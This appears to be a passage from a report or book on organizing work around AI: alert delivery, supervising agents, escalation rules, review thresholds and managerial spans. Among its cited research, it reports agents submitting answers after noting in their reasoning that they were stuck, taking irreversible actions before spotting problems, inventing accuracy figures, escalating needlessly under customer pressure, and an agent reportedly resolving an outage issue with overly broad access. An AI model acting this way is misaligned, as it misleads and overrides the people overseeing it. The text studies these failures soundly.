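An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it, which can take a lot of work. Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch estimated each emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis, a deadly complication of infection, within four hours. It updated this estimate every hour and checked every five minutes whether patients met the criteria for sepsis, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. On an average day, 14 patients met the criteria and 7 were at high risk.

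Duke sent these results to rapid response nurses, who monitored the emergency department from elsewhere in the hospital. A nurse read the patient's record and phoned the doctor. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse made sure the patient received the recommended tests and treatment. Even at ten minutes per patient, 21 patients a day would take three and a half hours.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. Duke had planned the phone calls, but the nurses had to work out how to make doctors welcome them. They developed their own scripts, and one said she mentioned a detail from the record to show that she had read it. Another recalled doctors asking who she was and whether the call was about a lawsuit. A nurse could wait an hour or two to get through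 if the doctor was resuscitating someone.

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins use the term "repair work" for what nurses did to mend relationships that a new system had disrupted. The nurses had to get around professional hierarchies and manage doctors' reactions, which is work that organizations often overlook and undervalue. An organization can plan for it by estimating how long it takes to read, deliver and follow up on each alert, and then assigning those hours to a role.

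The doctors were less enthusiastic than the nurses. One complained that every call was disruptive, especially when it contained nothing new. Another said that whenever she ordered a blood culture, a call came an hour later, even though she had ordered the test because she was already thinking about infection. A monitor is more useful if it takes into account what people have already done. For example, once a clerk has opened a safety report on a batch, the refund desk should stop alerting her to leaks from it.

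### Supervising an agent

With AI agents, people are often the ones who monitor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops or someone interrupts it.)

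Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The news site The Decoder is more skeptical and writes that these users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. The data fit both readings because they don't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns in which users didn't intervene.

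They also don't show whether people interrupted in time or for good reasons. About a third of interruptions added missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. At the time, new users started with settings that required approval for each action, which could explain part of the difference in approvals. Most of these users write software, which they can test by running it, whereas a mistake like wrongly refusing a refund produces no error message.

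Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A refund desk can make these stops more useful by listing the facts its AI agent must ask about, such as whether the customer was hurt.

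More knowledgeable users also have more agent activity to monitor. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that an expert's instruction typically leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice's. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. This suggests having people review the plan and the results while software checks the steps. For example, before an agent handles 300 similar refunds, a clerk could review its plan. Software could then compare each payment with that plan, and the clerk could read a sample of the finished cases.

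### When only disagreement needs a reason

Asking people for a reason can reveal what they know that the AI doesn't, but if they have to give one only when they depart from the AI's recommendation, agreeing becomes the easy choice. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, found this in interviews with 16 people who use AI at work. Doctors treated evaluating and overriding AI as a normal part of their job. In the five management cases, which included scheduling, hiring and allocating resources, following the AI's output was expected and required little explanation, but deviating from it required a defense. A recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

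Five people are too few to show how common this is, but a refund desk could easily create the same situation. If the clerk has to write a paragraph whenever she overrides the agent but nothing when she agrees, she will probably override it less often, and her manager may conclude that the agent has improved. It would be better to ask her for a short reason in a random sample of all cases, including those where she agreed.

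Some deviations affect other people. A supply chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that when workers ignore the system's output, it "breaks everything for everyone else". In such cases, the worker should tell the affected colleagues what will change, which they need more than a justification.

People also need a way to question patterns. One worker at a multinational chain noticed that the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar and wondered whether speed was the reason. Each day's schedule could look reasonable, so explaining one assignment would not answer the question. Workers would need to see how the system had distributed the stations over several weeks. The same worker missed talking to managers and colleagues, because the system had made many of those conversations unnecessary. A short weekly meeting about strange assignments would bring back some of those conversations.

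### Early warning without constant surveillance

The argument for early warning is that many mistakes are easy to fix at first and hard to fix later. A clinician can change a prescription in seconds while the patient is still in the room. Monitoring has also become cheap. In the randomized trial, the model cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower.

AI monitoring costs so little that organizations will be tempted to monitor everything, and people may change how they behave when they feel watched. One doctor at Duke described imagining the Sepsis Watch team upstairs looking down, but thought this was partly good because it made people more alert to sepsis. At Penda, managers could see the notes, alerts and final records from more than 8,000 checks a day. A clinician who knows this might follow an alert she believes is wrong, or reword her notes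 until the red result disappears. Penda's clinicians showed little sign of resenting the tool, though. All 36 who answered an anonymous survey said it improved the quality of their care, but more than a third of those with access did not respond.

An organization can reduce the conflict by monitoring the work and leaving the worker alone where possible. The shop can check that a payment matches the approved amount without recording keystrokes or breaks. The person doing the work should see an alert first and have time to fix the problem. Managers can then get totals by type of problem, with names only when the harm is serious or the same problem recurs. They should look at how often the monitor was wrong as well as how often clerks ignored it. Using these reports to take decisions away from clerks is a separate choice.

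Workers should benefit from the data too. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that people need to see what they and others have achieved, get feedback on how effective their work is, and have a say in how they use the technology. At the refund desk, clerks could vote every month on which alert to change or remove, and the manager could veto decisions about safety alerts.

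The hardest choice is whether to compare people with their peers. Doing so may have helped Penda reduce ignored alerts, but a clerk who worries about her rank could start following bad advice. The shop could test this by showing half of its clerks only their own rate and the other half their own rate and the team's. It should count correct decisions as well as followed alerts, so that clerks get credit for rejecting false alarms.

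## Setting escalation paths

When a monitor flags a problem that the clerk can't settle, such as a possible safety defect, the case has to go to someone who can. A rule like "ask your supervisor" names a recipient, but the clerk also needs to know what to send, how long to wait and what to do if the supervisor is away.

### A complete path

Suppose a customer writes that her leaking coffee machine burned her hand. The table gives one possible path for her message.

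| Part | What the shop has to specify | The burned hand |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which cases leave the normal routine | Any mention or photograph of an injury |
| Recipient | A role, the person who holds it today and a deputy | The product safety manager, or her deputy |
| Evidence | What the sender passes on | The message, photographs, serial number, other leaks from the batch, and what the agent has not checked |
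| Time limit | When the recipient has to answer | Two hours |
| Work meanwhile | What stops and what continues | Sales of the batch stop; the refund claim continues as usual |
| No answer | Who gets the case next, and what happens by default | The head of operations gets it; sales stay stopped |
| Later cases | How far the answer applies | The manager states whether it covers this machine, the batch or the model |

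The evidence sent with an escalation should start with the question the recipient has to answer. In a refund case, that might be "May we keep selling the other 90 machines?" Without that question, the recipient may read the whole file and decide only about the refund.

The right default for an unanswered case depends on the stakes. If a supervisor doesn't respond to a $250 claim within a day, paying it costs little and spares the customer a longer wait. If nobody responds to a report of a burn, the shop should not resume sales. Software may have a default that nobody at the shop chose. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system whose review queue has a fixed capacity. Once the queue is full, the AI's answer goes out without review. This may be fine for small refunds but would be dangerous for injuries.

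The last row prevents two opposite mistakes. An agent that applies the manager's answer to only one claim will escalate again for each of the next 30 customers with the same defect. If it treats every answer as a precedent, a favor to one loyal customer can become the refund policy.

### Reasons to escalate

Uncertainty is the most familiar trigger for escalation. An agent may be unable to tell from a photograph whether a machine leaked or someone spilled water on it. Anyone with better information or judgment can help, including a stronger AI. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate computers, in which a weaker model can hand difficult tasks to a stronger one. This raised the success rate from 41% to 68%, at about three times the cost. Monitoring the stronger model after the handoff raised the rate to 74%, so a case may still need monitoring after it reaches a better decision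 maker.

High stakes can justify a review even when the agent is fairly sure. Novelty is a separate trigger because the agent's confidence is less informative in unfamiliar cases. An agent that has handled 10,000 claims for new machines may be just as confident about its first claim for a secondhand machine. The shop can base the novelty trigger on facts that software can check, such as whether a claim is among the first 50 for a new type of product.

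Missing authority has nothing to do with confidence. The agent may be certain that a $340 refund is correct and still have no right to pay it. A stronger AI doesn't help here, because only someone with the decision right can release the payment. (Employees' own safety concerns need a separate path, since the usual recipient may be part of the problem.)

When the clerk and the agent disagree, both may be confident. The person who decides should see both views, as with conflicting entries in the shared context.

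The shop should record the reason for each escalation because different reasons need different remedies. If most cases are escalated for lack of authority and the supervisor approves nearly all of them, a higher limit may help, but it won't reduce escalations caused by blurry photographs.

Checking for reasons to escalate only at the start of a task is not enough, because some appear after work has begun. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight situations in which an agent should hold back. The agent can recognize five of them beforehand: a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction, conflicting constraints, high stakes or the lack of a necessary tool. The other three arise during the work, when a tool fails, two sources conflict or a new risk appears.

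### When a review is worth its cost

For uncertainty and stakes, a short calculation gives a threshold. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, r the chance that the reviewer corrects the error, L the loss this avoids and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the reviewer misses a share 1 − r of the errors, and the shop also pays c. The review is worthwhile when

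p × L > p × (1 − r) × L + c

which simplifies to

p × r × L > c, or p > c / (r × L)

Suppose an error would cost $2,000 and the reviewer corrects 80% of errors. A review costs $40, including her time and a technician's opinion. The threshold is 40 / (0.8 × 2,000) = 2.5%, so the agent should escalate unless it is at least 97.5% likely to be right. The threshold changes a lot with the stakes and the reviewer:

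| Case, with a review cost of $40 | L | r | Escalate if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small refund | $150 | 0.8 | 33% |
| The example above | $2,000 | 0.8 | 2.5% |
| The same, but the reviewer rarely finds errors | $2,000 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Possible injury | $50,000 | 0.8 | 0.1% |

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a similar rule: if the AI knows its true chance of being right, escalating when that chance is below 1 − c/L uniquely minimizes the expected cost. The formula has no r because it treats the human's answer as correct. With r = 0.8, this assumption only lowers the threshold for p from 2.5% to 2%. With r = 0.2, it lowers the threshold from 10% to 2%, so the organization would send many cases to people who are unlikely to improve them.

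Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions, which my simple formula leaves out. If they overturn 1% of correct decisions and each such mistake costs $500, the escalation threshold rises from 2.5% to about 2.8%.

### What happens when the confidence is wrong

The rule needs a good estimate of p, which the agent may not have. Suppose it estimates a 1% chance of error when the real chance is 5%. It keeps the case, although a $40 review would have avoided an expected loss of $80. Over 1,000 such cases, the shop loses $40,000 by not reviewing them. An agent with the opposite bias pays $40 for a review that avoids an expected loss of only $16.

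A low threshold makes this harder, because the agent has to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 3%. A clean record over a few weeks is weak evidence, because an agent that is wrong 2.5% of the time has an 8% chance of getting 100 cases in a row right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether people rated a comment as toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, they also told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. From this they worked out the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. That accuracy ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two other models, which would usually escalate even if they were certain to be right. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini,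 it was 91%.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy, overestimating it in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. An average over all of a refund desk's claims could hide similar errors on particular types of claim.

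These models are no longer current, but the experiments also suggest a remedy. After the researchers trained one model to work through the cost calculation, it made nearly perfect escalation decisions, even on a type of task it had not trained on. When they withheld the accuracy figure, it made one up, and only about 84% of its decisions were right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which relies largely on simulation, likewise finds that escalation to a stronger model fails when the weaker one is confidently wrong.

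An organization should therefore supply the error rate instead of asking the agent for it. The shop can sort finished claims by type and by the agent's stated confidence, count the errors in each group and use those rates for new claims. This will not work for novel cases, which have no such record.

### Whether agents ask at the right time

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each. An agent could get a missing fact only by asking a simulated colleague about it. Models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the facts, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask.

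Two measures show how the agents failed: recall, the share of missing facts that an agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that concerned a missing fact. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex had a recall of 14% and a precision of 55%, so it mostly guessed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher recall, 61%, and a similar precision, 54%. But in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Its recall on the database tasks fell to 11% when it could read the instructions but not explore the database, so it identified most of the gaps by exploring.

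Some newer models are much better at judging when to ask. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77, compared with 38 for Opus 4.6, the best model in the April paper. The paper gave Opus 4.6 only 24%, so it is safer to compare scores only within the leaderboard. Newly added models ranged from 35 for Mistral Large 4 to 77 for Fable 5.2, so buying a recent model doesn't guarantee good judgment about when to ask.

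HiL-Bench is limited as a guide for offices because every task requires the agent to ask questions, which favors an agent that always expects a gap. AgentAbstain avoids this by pairing each task the agent should complete with a nearly identical one where it should hold back. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Current models would probably do better, since Liu and colleagues ran the test before they came out.

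AgentAbstain also found that some agents detected a problem only after taking an irreversible step. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight, then fail to book another and apologize. At the refund desk, software should therefore check the escalation triggers before each step that is hard to undo, whether or not the agent detects a need for help.

Escalation can work well when the job is narrow and the reasons for a handoff are known. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for handoffs by an agent that sorts customers' cases in a regulated business. These are the developers' own results, and they don't show how the agent would handle unforeseen kinds of cases.

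### Reviewers' limited time

Even a well-timed question has to wait if the reviewer is busy. A simple queue shows how quickly this gets worse. Suppose one reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour on average, cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait in hours before a review starts is

arrivals / (capacity × (capacity − arrivals))

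At 8 arrivals an hour, this is 8 / (10 × 2) = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. At 9.5 arrivals, it is 9.5 / (10 × 0.5) = 1.9 hours, or 114 minutes. Arrivals rise by 19%, but the wait becomes nearly five times as long. The reviewer can't save up her idle minutes for later, so when she has almost none, a busy spell takes a very long time to clear. (These are long-run averages. If she starts every day with an empty queue, the waits will be shorter.)

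Each additional case also delays the cases behind it, and the threshold should account for this delay. The last column of the table returns to the $2,000 error and assumes that each hour a case waits costs the shop $5, in addition to the $40 review.

| Arrivals per hour | Average wait | Waiting time that one more case adds for everyone | Escalate if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 minutes | 2.4 hours | 3.3% |
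| 9 | 54 minutes | 9.9 hours | 5.6% |
| 9.5 | 114 minutes | 39.9 hours | 15% |

At 9.5 arrivals an hour, the shop should let the agent handle many cases that it would send to the reviewer on a quieter day. It should still escalate a possible injury with a $50,000 loss at any error risk above about 0.6%, and put that case at the front of the queue.

If the threshold stays at 15% for weeks, the shop is accepting errors that another reviewer could prevent. It can calculate whether those errors cost more than that reviewer's salary.

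### Deferring cases under workload limits

Researchers call the general problem "learning to defer". At first, they mostly asked whether a person or a model was more likely to be right and ignored how many cases the person already had.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies when an AI should send posts to human reviewers whose capacity is limited. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers. Platforms typically send a post to a person if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed limits. This sends too many posts to review when there are many posts or few reviewers, and too few on quiet days. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the AI outweighs the delay that reviewing it would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already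 waiting. In their simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

Saketos and colleagues prove that the best threshold in their model depends on the current backlog and the time remaining. The system gets feedback on the AI's accuracy only from the cases it sends to people. If early results make the AI look too accurate on some type of case, the system stops sending that type and gets no more reviews that could correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore assumes low accuracy until enough reviews show otherwise. A refund desk has the same problem and also needs to check some cases it didn't escalate. In tests on medical exam questions, accounting for the backlog didn't help when reviewers could keep up, but was essential when they couldn't.

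Reviewers also differ in how accurately they judge a given case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that estimates how likely each fraud analyst is to judge a given alert correctly, then assigns alerts within each analyst's workload limit. Without limits, an analyst who is better than everyone else would get every alert. The system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The nine analysts were simulated, partly because there is little data on several people judging the same cases.

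A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a person's performance varies with the amount of work she has already done, and sets upper and lower limits on her workload. In the $2,000 example, if a tired reviewer corrects half the errors instead of 80%, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 4%.

This research gives good reasons to make thresholds depend on workload, but it relies mostly on mathematical models and simulated reviewers. Saketos et al. and Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right. A shop could start with two thresholds, one for normal days and one for when more than ten cases are waiting, and see whether total losses fall.

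### When fewer customers ask for a manager

Customers escalate too, by asking to speak to a manager. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its human support staff an AI assistant to suggest replies, and found that customers then asked for a manager less often. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that the study covered 5,179 support agents and that productivity and customer sentiment improved. Newer and less skilled workers benefited most, with little benefit for the most experienced.

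The assistant used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and a person still decided what to send, so the study provides little evidence about current agents that talk to customers directly. It does suggest that better support at the first point of contact can reduce the load on managers without a stricter threshold for escalation.

A drop in requests for a manager is an improvement only if staff solved the customers' problems. A shop could also reduce requests by hiding the button for reaching a person. It should check whether customers who didn't ask for a manager came back with the same complaint.

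### Amazon's disputed sign-off rules

In December 2025, a disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused this and at least one other outage. Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS and blamed the December disruption on misconfigured access controls, not AI. It confirmed adding safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use.

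The change is therefore certain, but the part AI played is uncertain. According to The Stack, Amazon said that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, while a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. Both accounts could be true. An agent with too much access can do more damage, so reviewing access is a sensible response to either.

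The published rule is incomplete as an escalation path. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. Amazon also didn't say what happens when no peer is available during an outage, when waiting for approval could do more harm than the change. It may have settled these points internally.

A better-known story from March 2026 is less certain. After several outages of Amazon's retail site, *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

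Other reports describe a broader rule. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents about "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day reset in which changes to about 335 critical systems needed two reviewers. These reports could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule applied to all changes, not only AI-assisted ones.

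It would also make more sense to require senior review for changes to critical systems than for AI-assisted changes. When engineers use AI for most of their work, nearly every change is AI-assisted, and senior engineers would soon have a queue like the one at 9.5 arrivals an hour. A senior engineer might still have missed the bad advice. If she had checked it against the same outdated wiki, r would have been close to zero. Sending her the source and its date would have given her a better chance of catching the error.

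### Recognizing a path that isn't working

A supervisor who approves nearly every case unchanged may be getting too many escalations, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell. In the $2,000 example, a review costs $40, so reviews pay for themselves if at least 2% of them prevent a loss. They could be worth her time even if she approves 97% of cases. For $150 refunds, about 27% of reviews would have to prevent a loss. The shop should therefore judge the approval rate against the amount at stake, separately for each trigger.

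Customer pressure can also cause needless escalations. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 20 models with simulated customers. When customers kept talking after the agent had made its decision, one persistent type got a handoff in 31.2% of conversations, compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. Graders marked 152 of those 179 handoffs as wrong. In one case, 17 of the 20 models passed the customer to a manager when they could have answered the question and closed the case. If a refund desk's escalations mostly follow a third or fourth message, its agent may be responding to persistence rather than new facts.

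Too few escalations are harder to notice than too many because the missed cases never reach a person. The shop can review reversed payments and customer complaints and count how many of those cases the agent handled without escalating. It should also watch for sudden drops in escalations after a new model or instruction. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a customer support system that attaches a reason code to each escalation. Its operators monitor missed escalations by type of risk and by language. A steady total can hide a problem, such as an agent that escalates more billing questions but stops recognizing injuries that customers describe in Spanish.

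Cases can also circulate without an owner. Suppose the refund desk sends the burned-hand case to product safety, which asks the supplier team for a test result. The supplier team thinks the legal department should decide, and the legal department returns the case to the refund desk as a customer matter. Each team meets its target by answering within two hours, but nobody has decided whether to sell the machines.

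To find such cases, the shop should measure time from the first escalation, not the latest handoff, and count each case's handoffs. It should be especially suspicious of cases assigned to a shared mailbox. Whoever sends a case should own it until a named person accepts it. After a second handoff, the case should go to a manager whose only task is to choose who will decide. She can do this in a few minutes without knowing anything about seals.

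## Deciding how many managers and layers to keep

Most escalated cases go to a manager, so the number of managers an organization needs depends heavily on how many questions workers escalate. AI can answer some of those questions, but it can also leave managers with the hardest ones or help each worker take on so much work that more questions come up. Organizations usually describe the resulting management structure by its span of control, the number of people or agents one manager supervises, and its managerial intensity, the share of managers among all employees.

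### Workers solve common problems and pass up the rest

The economist Luis Garicano published the standard model of knowledge hierarchies in 2000. In the model, workers solve common problems and pass the rest to a manager who knows more, so the company doesn't have to teach everyone how to solve rare problems. The model assumes that workers recognize the problems they can't solve.

In a simple version, each worker meets one problem per period. F is the share of problems solved below the manager, and h is the time she spends on each question, as a fraction of the period. Then

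span = 1 / (h × (1 − F))

Suppose each refund clerk gets one problem an hour, solves 80% of these problems (F = 0.8) and passes the rest to a manager, who needs half an hour for each (h = 0.5). Each clerk takes up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the manager's time, so the manager can supervise 10 clerks. The table shows how AI could change this in a company with 1,000 workers, if managers at every level have the same span.

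| Situation | Span | Managers | Layers of managers | Managerial intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 111 | 3 | 10% |
| AI raises F to 0.9 | 20 | 54 | 3 | 5% |
| F is 0.9, but the remaining questions take twice as long | 10 | 111 | 3 | 10% |
| F is 0.9, but each worker brings three times as many problems | about 7 | 168 | 4 | 14% |

Doubling the span halves the number of managers but doesn't remove a layer. To cover 1,000 workers with two layers, the span would have to be about 32.

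The remaining questions will probably take longer, because AI tends to take over the easy ones. Suppose half of the questions that reached the manager took 15 minutes and half took 45. If AI answers all the short ones, it removes half of her questions but only a quarter of her work, and her span rises from 10 to about 13 instead of 20.

Workers may also bring more problems. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, relays executives' accounts of two- or three-person teams that have become ten to a hundred times as productive with AI. Their projects now run into the work of legal, marketing, engineering and sales, and cause infighting. These are anecdotes, but even if problems only tripled, workers would have to solve almost 97% of them without the manager for the span to stay at 20.

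The formula also assumes the manager is always busy, which would leave questions in a very long queue. If she keeps a fifth of her time free, the span of 10 becomes 8.

### When AI joins the hierarchy

A company can change F by hiring and training different people, so the effect of AI depends on how the company responds to it.

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs extend Garicano's model by letting AI take either position in the hierarchy. If AI knows about as much as a worker, it does routine work and more people handle the problems it can't solve. If it knows as much as a manager, people do more of the routine work and bring their questions to the AI. An agent that settles ordinary refunds is in the worker's position, and one that explains warranty clauses to clerks is in the manager's. As Farach (2026) points out in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, the model's key assumption is that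 communication costs don't depend on AI. The model therefore leaves out AI that shortens the conversation between a clerk and her manager.

Managerial intensity becomes hard to interpret when agents do the routine work, because if every employee directs agents, they could all be called managers. It is clearer to count separately how many people and how many agents each person supervises.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds AI errors that look like good answers. In its model, a firm adopts AI mainly if such errors are rare enough. As the AI improves, the firm hires less knowledgeable workers, which can narrow the span. For example, the shop's experienced clerks might solve 90% of problems with AI, but the shop replaces them with cheaper clerks who solve 75% with the same AI. Each new clerk takes up 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 of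 the manager's time, so the span falls to 8. The shop then needs more managers than it did before it had AI, though it may still save money on wages.

Checking the AI's answers takes time too. If clerks and AI solve 90% of problems and the manager spends three minutes checking each answer, the span is between 10 and 11 instead of 20. But Xu and colleagues find that checking can also widen the span, because the firm adjusts to it. The firm may keep more knowledgeable workers when managers have to review everything. Xu and colleagues also find that as productivity rises, firms employ fewer but more knowledgeable workers, and spans gradually widen.

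The key assumption is that firms choose how much their workers know. An established company can't change this quickly, so its spans of control might follow the simple formula for several years.

### The part of a manager's time that AI can't reduce

Farach, who works at Microsoft, models AI as "coordination-compressing capital", which reduces the time a manager spends coordinating each worker. The key assumption is that some of this time, the floor, doesn't shrink. Managers spend it on consequential decisions where nobody can easily test the alternatives first. At a newspaper, for example, AI can write up routine news, but an editor still decides whether to publish a disputed story. Choosing between two versions of a web page isn't part of the floor if a team can easily test both.

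The manager's time per worker is

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

where c₀ is the time before AI, f is the floor, K is the firm's stock of coordination AI and γ is how effective it is. The span is 1/c, so it can never exceed 1/f. In the refund example, c₀ is 0.1. Suppose 40% of that is time AI can't reduce, so f is 0.04.

| Share of the reducible time that AI removes | Span without a floor | Span with a floor of 0.04 |
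|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 14 |
| 90% | 100 | 22 |
| All | Unlimited | 25 |

In Farach's model, spans of control widen at first as companies adopt AI and then level off, while the number of managers falls toward a minimum above zero. Companies could test these predictions most directly by checking whether managers still spend as much time per worker on consequential decisions after AI has taken over routine coordination. Researchers would have to classify decisions by how costly, slow or irreversible they are before looking at the spans, to avoid fitting the categories to the result.

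The model also predicts managers' pay, if the pool of managers is fixed and pay depends on team size. Pay gaps last only if managers have different floors. When all managers have the same floor, those who benefit more from AI earn more for a while, but the gap closes as everyone approaches the same maximum span.

Nobody has measured the minimum number of managers or layers an organization needs. Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues in which AI models chose correctly 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21% of the time when finding out which choice was right would take substantial later work. This suggests that some decisions are hard for AI, but it doesn't show how much of a manager's time those decisions take or whether they will stay hard.

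The floor also has to grow with the number of workers to limit the span. A manager who spends a day a week on planning regardless of team size has less time for her team, but this alone doesn't limit the span. Deciding whether to recall a batch of coffee machines also takes about as long with 10 clerks as with 20. Talking with each clerk about her work, however, takes more time as the team grows.

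### What happened after companies adopted collaboration tools

The most detailed evidence on technology and the number of managers comes from a study of software that predates AI agents. In *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026) studied Jira, Smartsheet and Clarizen in a sample of 3,017 US public firms from 2010 to 2019. These tools let colleagues plan tasks, share documents and see each other's progress.

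The researchers combined about 27 million job postings with online career profiles. They inferred from the postings which companies had adopted the tools and when. They then compared changes at adopters with changes at other firms over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes permanent differences between companies and trends that affect all of them equally.

After adoption, managerial intensity fell by 3.2%. In a company with 10,000 employees and 1,000 managers, that would mean about 32 fewer managers. Postings for nonmanagerial jobs used 5% to 7% more language about skills for decentralized work, such as making decisions independently and coordinating with peers. Adopters also hired fewer managers per nonmanager and asked new managers for fewer skills.

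The number of managers and the job postings changed in the direction the researchers had predicted, and the result held up under many checks. But companies chose when to adopt the tools, so a firm that had already decided to rely on self-managing teams might have bought Jira as part of that plan. The wording of a job posting is also only indirect evidence of who makes decisions after someone is hired.

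The study counts only middle and senior managers, not first-line supervisors. It therefore says little about how many clerks a refund supervisor can handle.

### Vertical and lateral technology

Gulati and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing technology that helps managers supervise from technology that helps workers manage without them. In later work they call the first kind vertical and the second lateral. Either can reduce the number of managers, but only lateral technology reliably moves decisions to workers.

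The earlier example had 10 clerks and a manager who spends half an hour on each of the 20 in every 100 problems that reach her. A vertical tool that summarizes the file could cut her time to 15 minutes per problem. A lateral tool that lets clerks settle delivery problems directly with the warehouse could halve the number of problems that reach her. By the span formula, either tool would raise her span to 20 clerks, and the organization chart would look the same. But she would still decide 20 of every 100 problems with the vertical tool, compared with 10 with the lateral tool.

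Older studies that Gulati and colleagues discuss fit this distinction fairly well. Bloom and colleagues found that workers had less autonomy in companies that used communication technology such as intranets. In companies that used information technology such as planning and design software, workers had more autonomy and plant managers had more direct reports. Workers may ask their managers more often when communication technology makes asking easy, and may not need to ask when information technology helps them find the answer themselves. Guadalupe and Wulf found that firms investing more in communication technology added management levels, so better technology doesn't always flatten a company.

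In autumn 2026, the three researchers applied the idea to AI in *Beyond Automation*, an article for INSEAD Knowledge. They use "OrgTech" to mean technologies that change how organizations divide work, coordinate teams, allocate decisions, monitor performance and resolve exceptions (INSEAD, *OrgTech*, 2026). They argue that the technology itself doesn't determine whether a company centralizes, according to Neely's commentary, also titled *Beyond automation* (2026).

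Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, adds that the choice often falls to whoever configures the agent, usually a project team solving a local problem. For example, a developer decides where an agent sends its warning about a suspicious batch. If it goes only to the supervisor, she gains control and work. If it goes to the clerk and the warehouse employee who can check the shelf, they may resolve the problem themselves. A business case that counts only hours saved would not distinguish between these options. Neely thinks the executive responsible for how the company operates should make this choice, and the company should reject any business case that doesn't specify what was chosen.

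To check which kind of tool it has, a company can sample cases from before and after the change and count how many a manager decided. This count is more informative than the number of managers.

### Whether AI adopters have fewer layers

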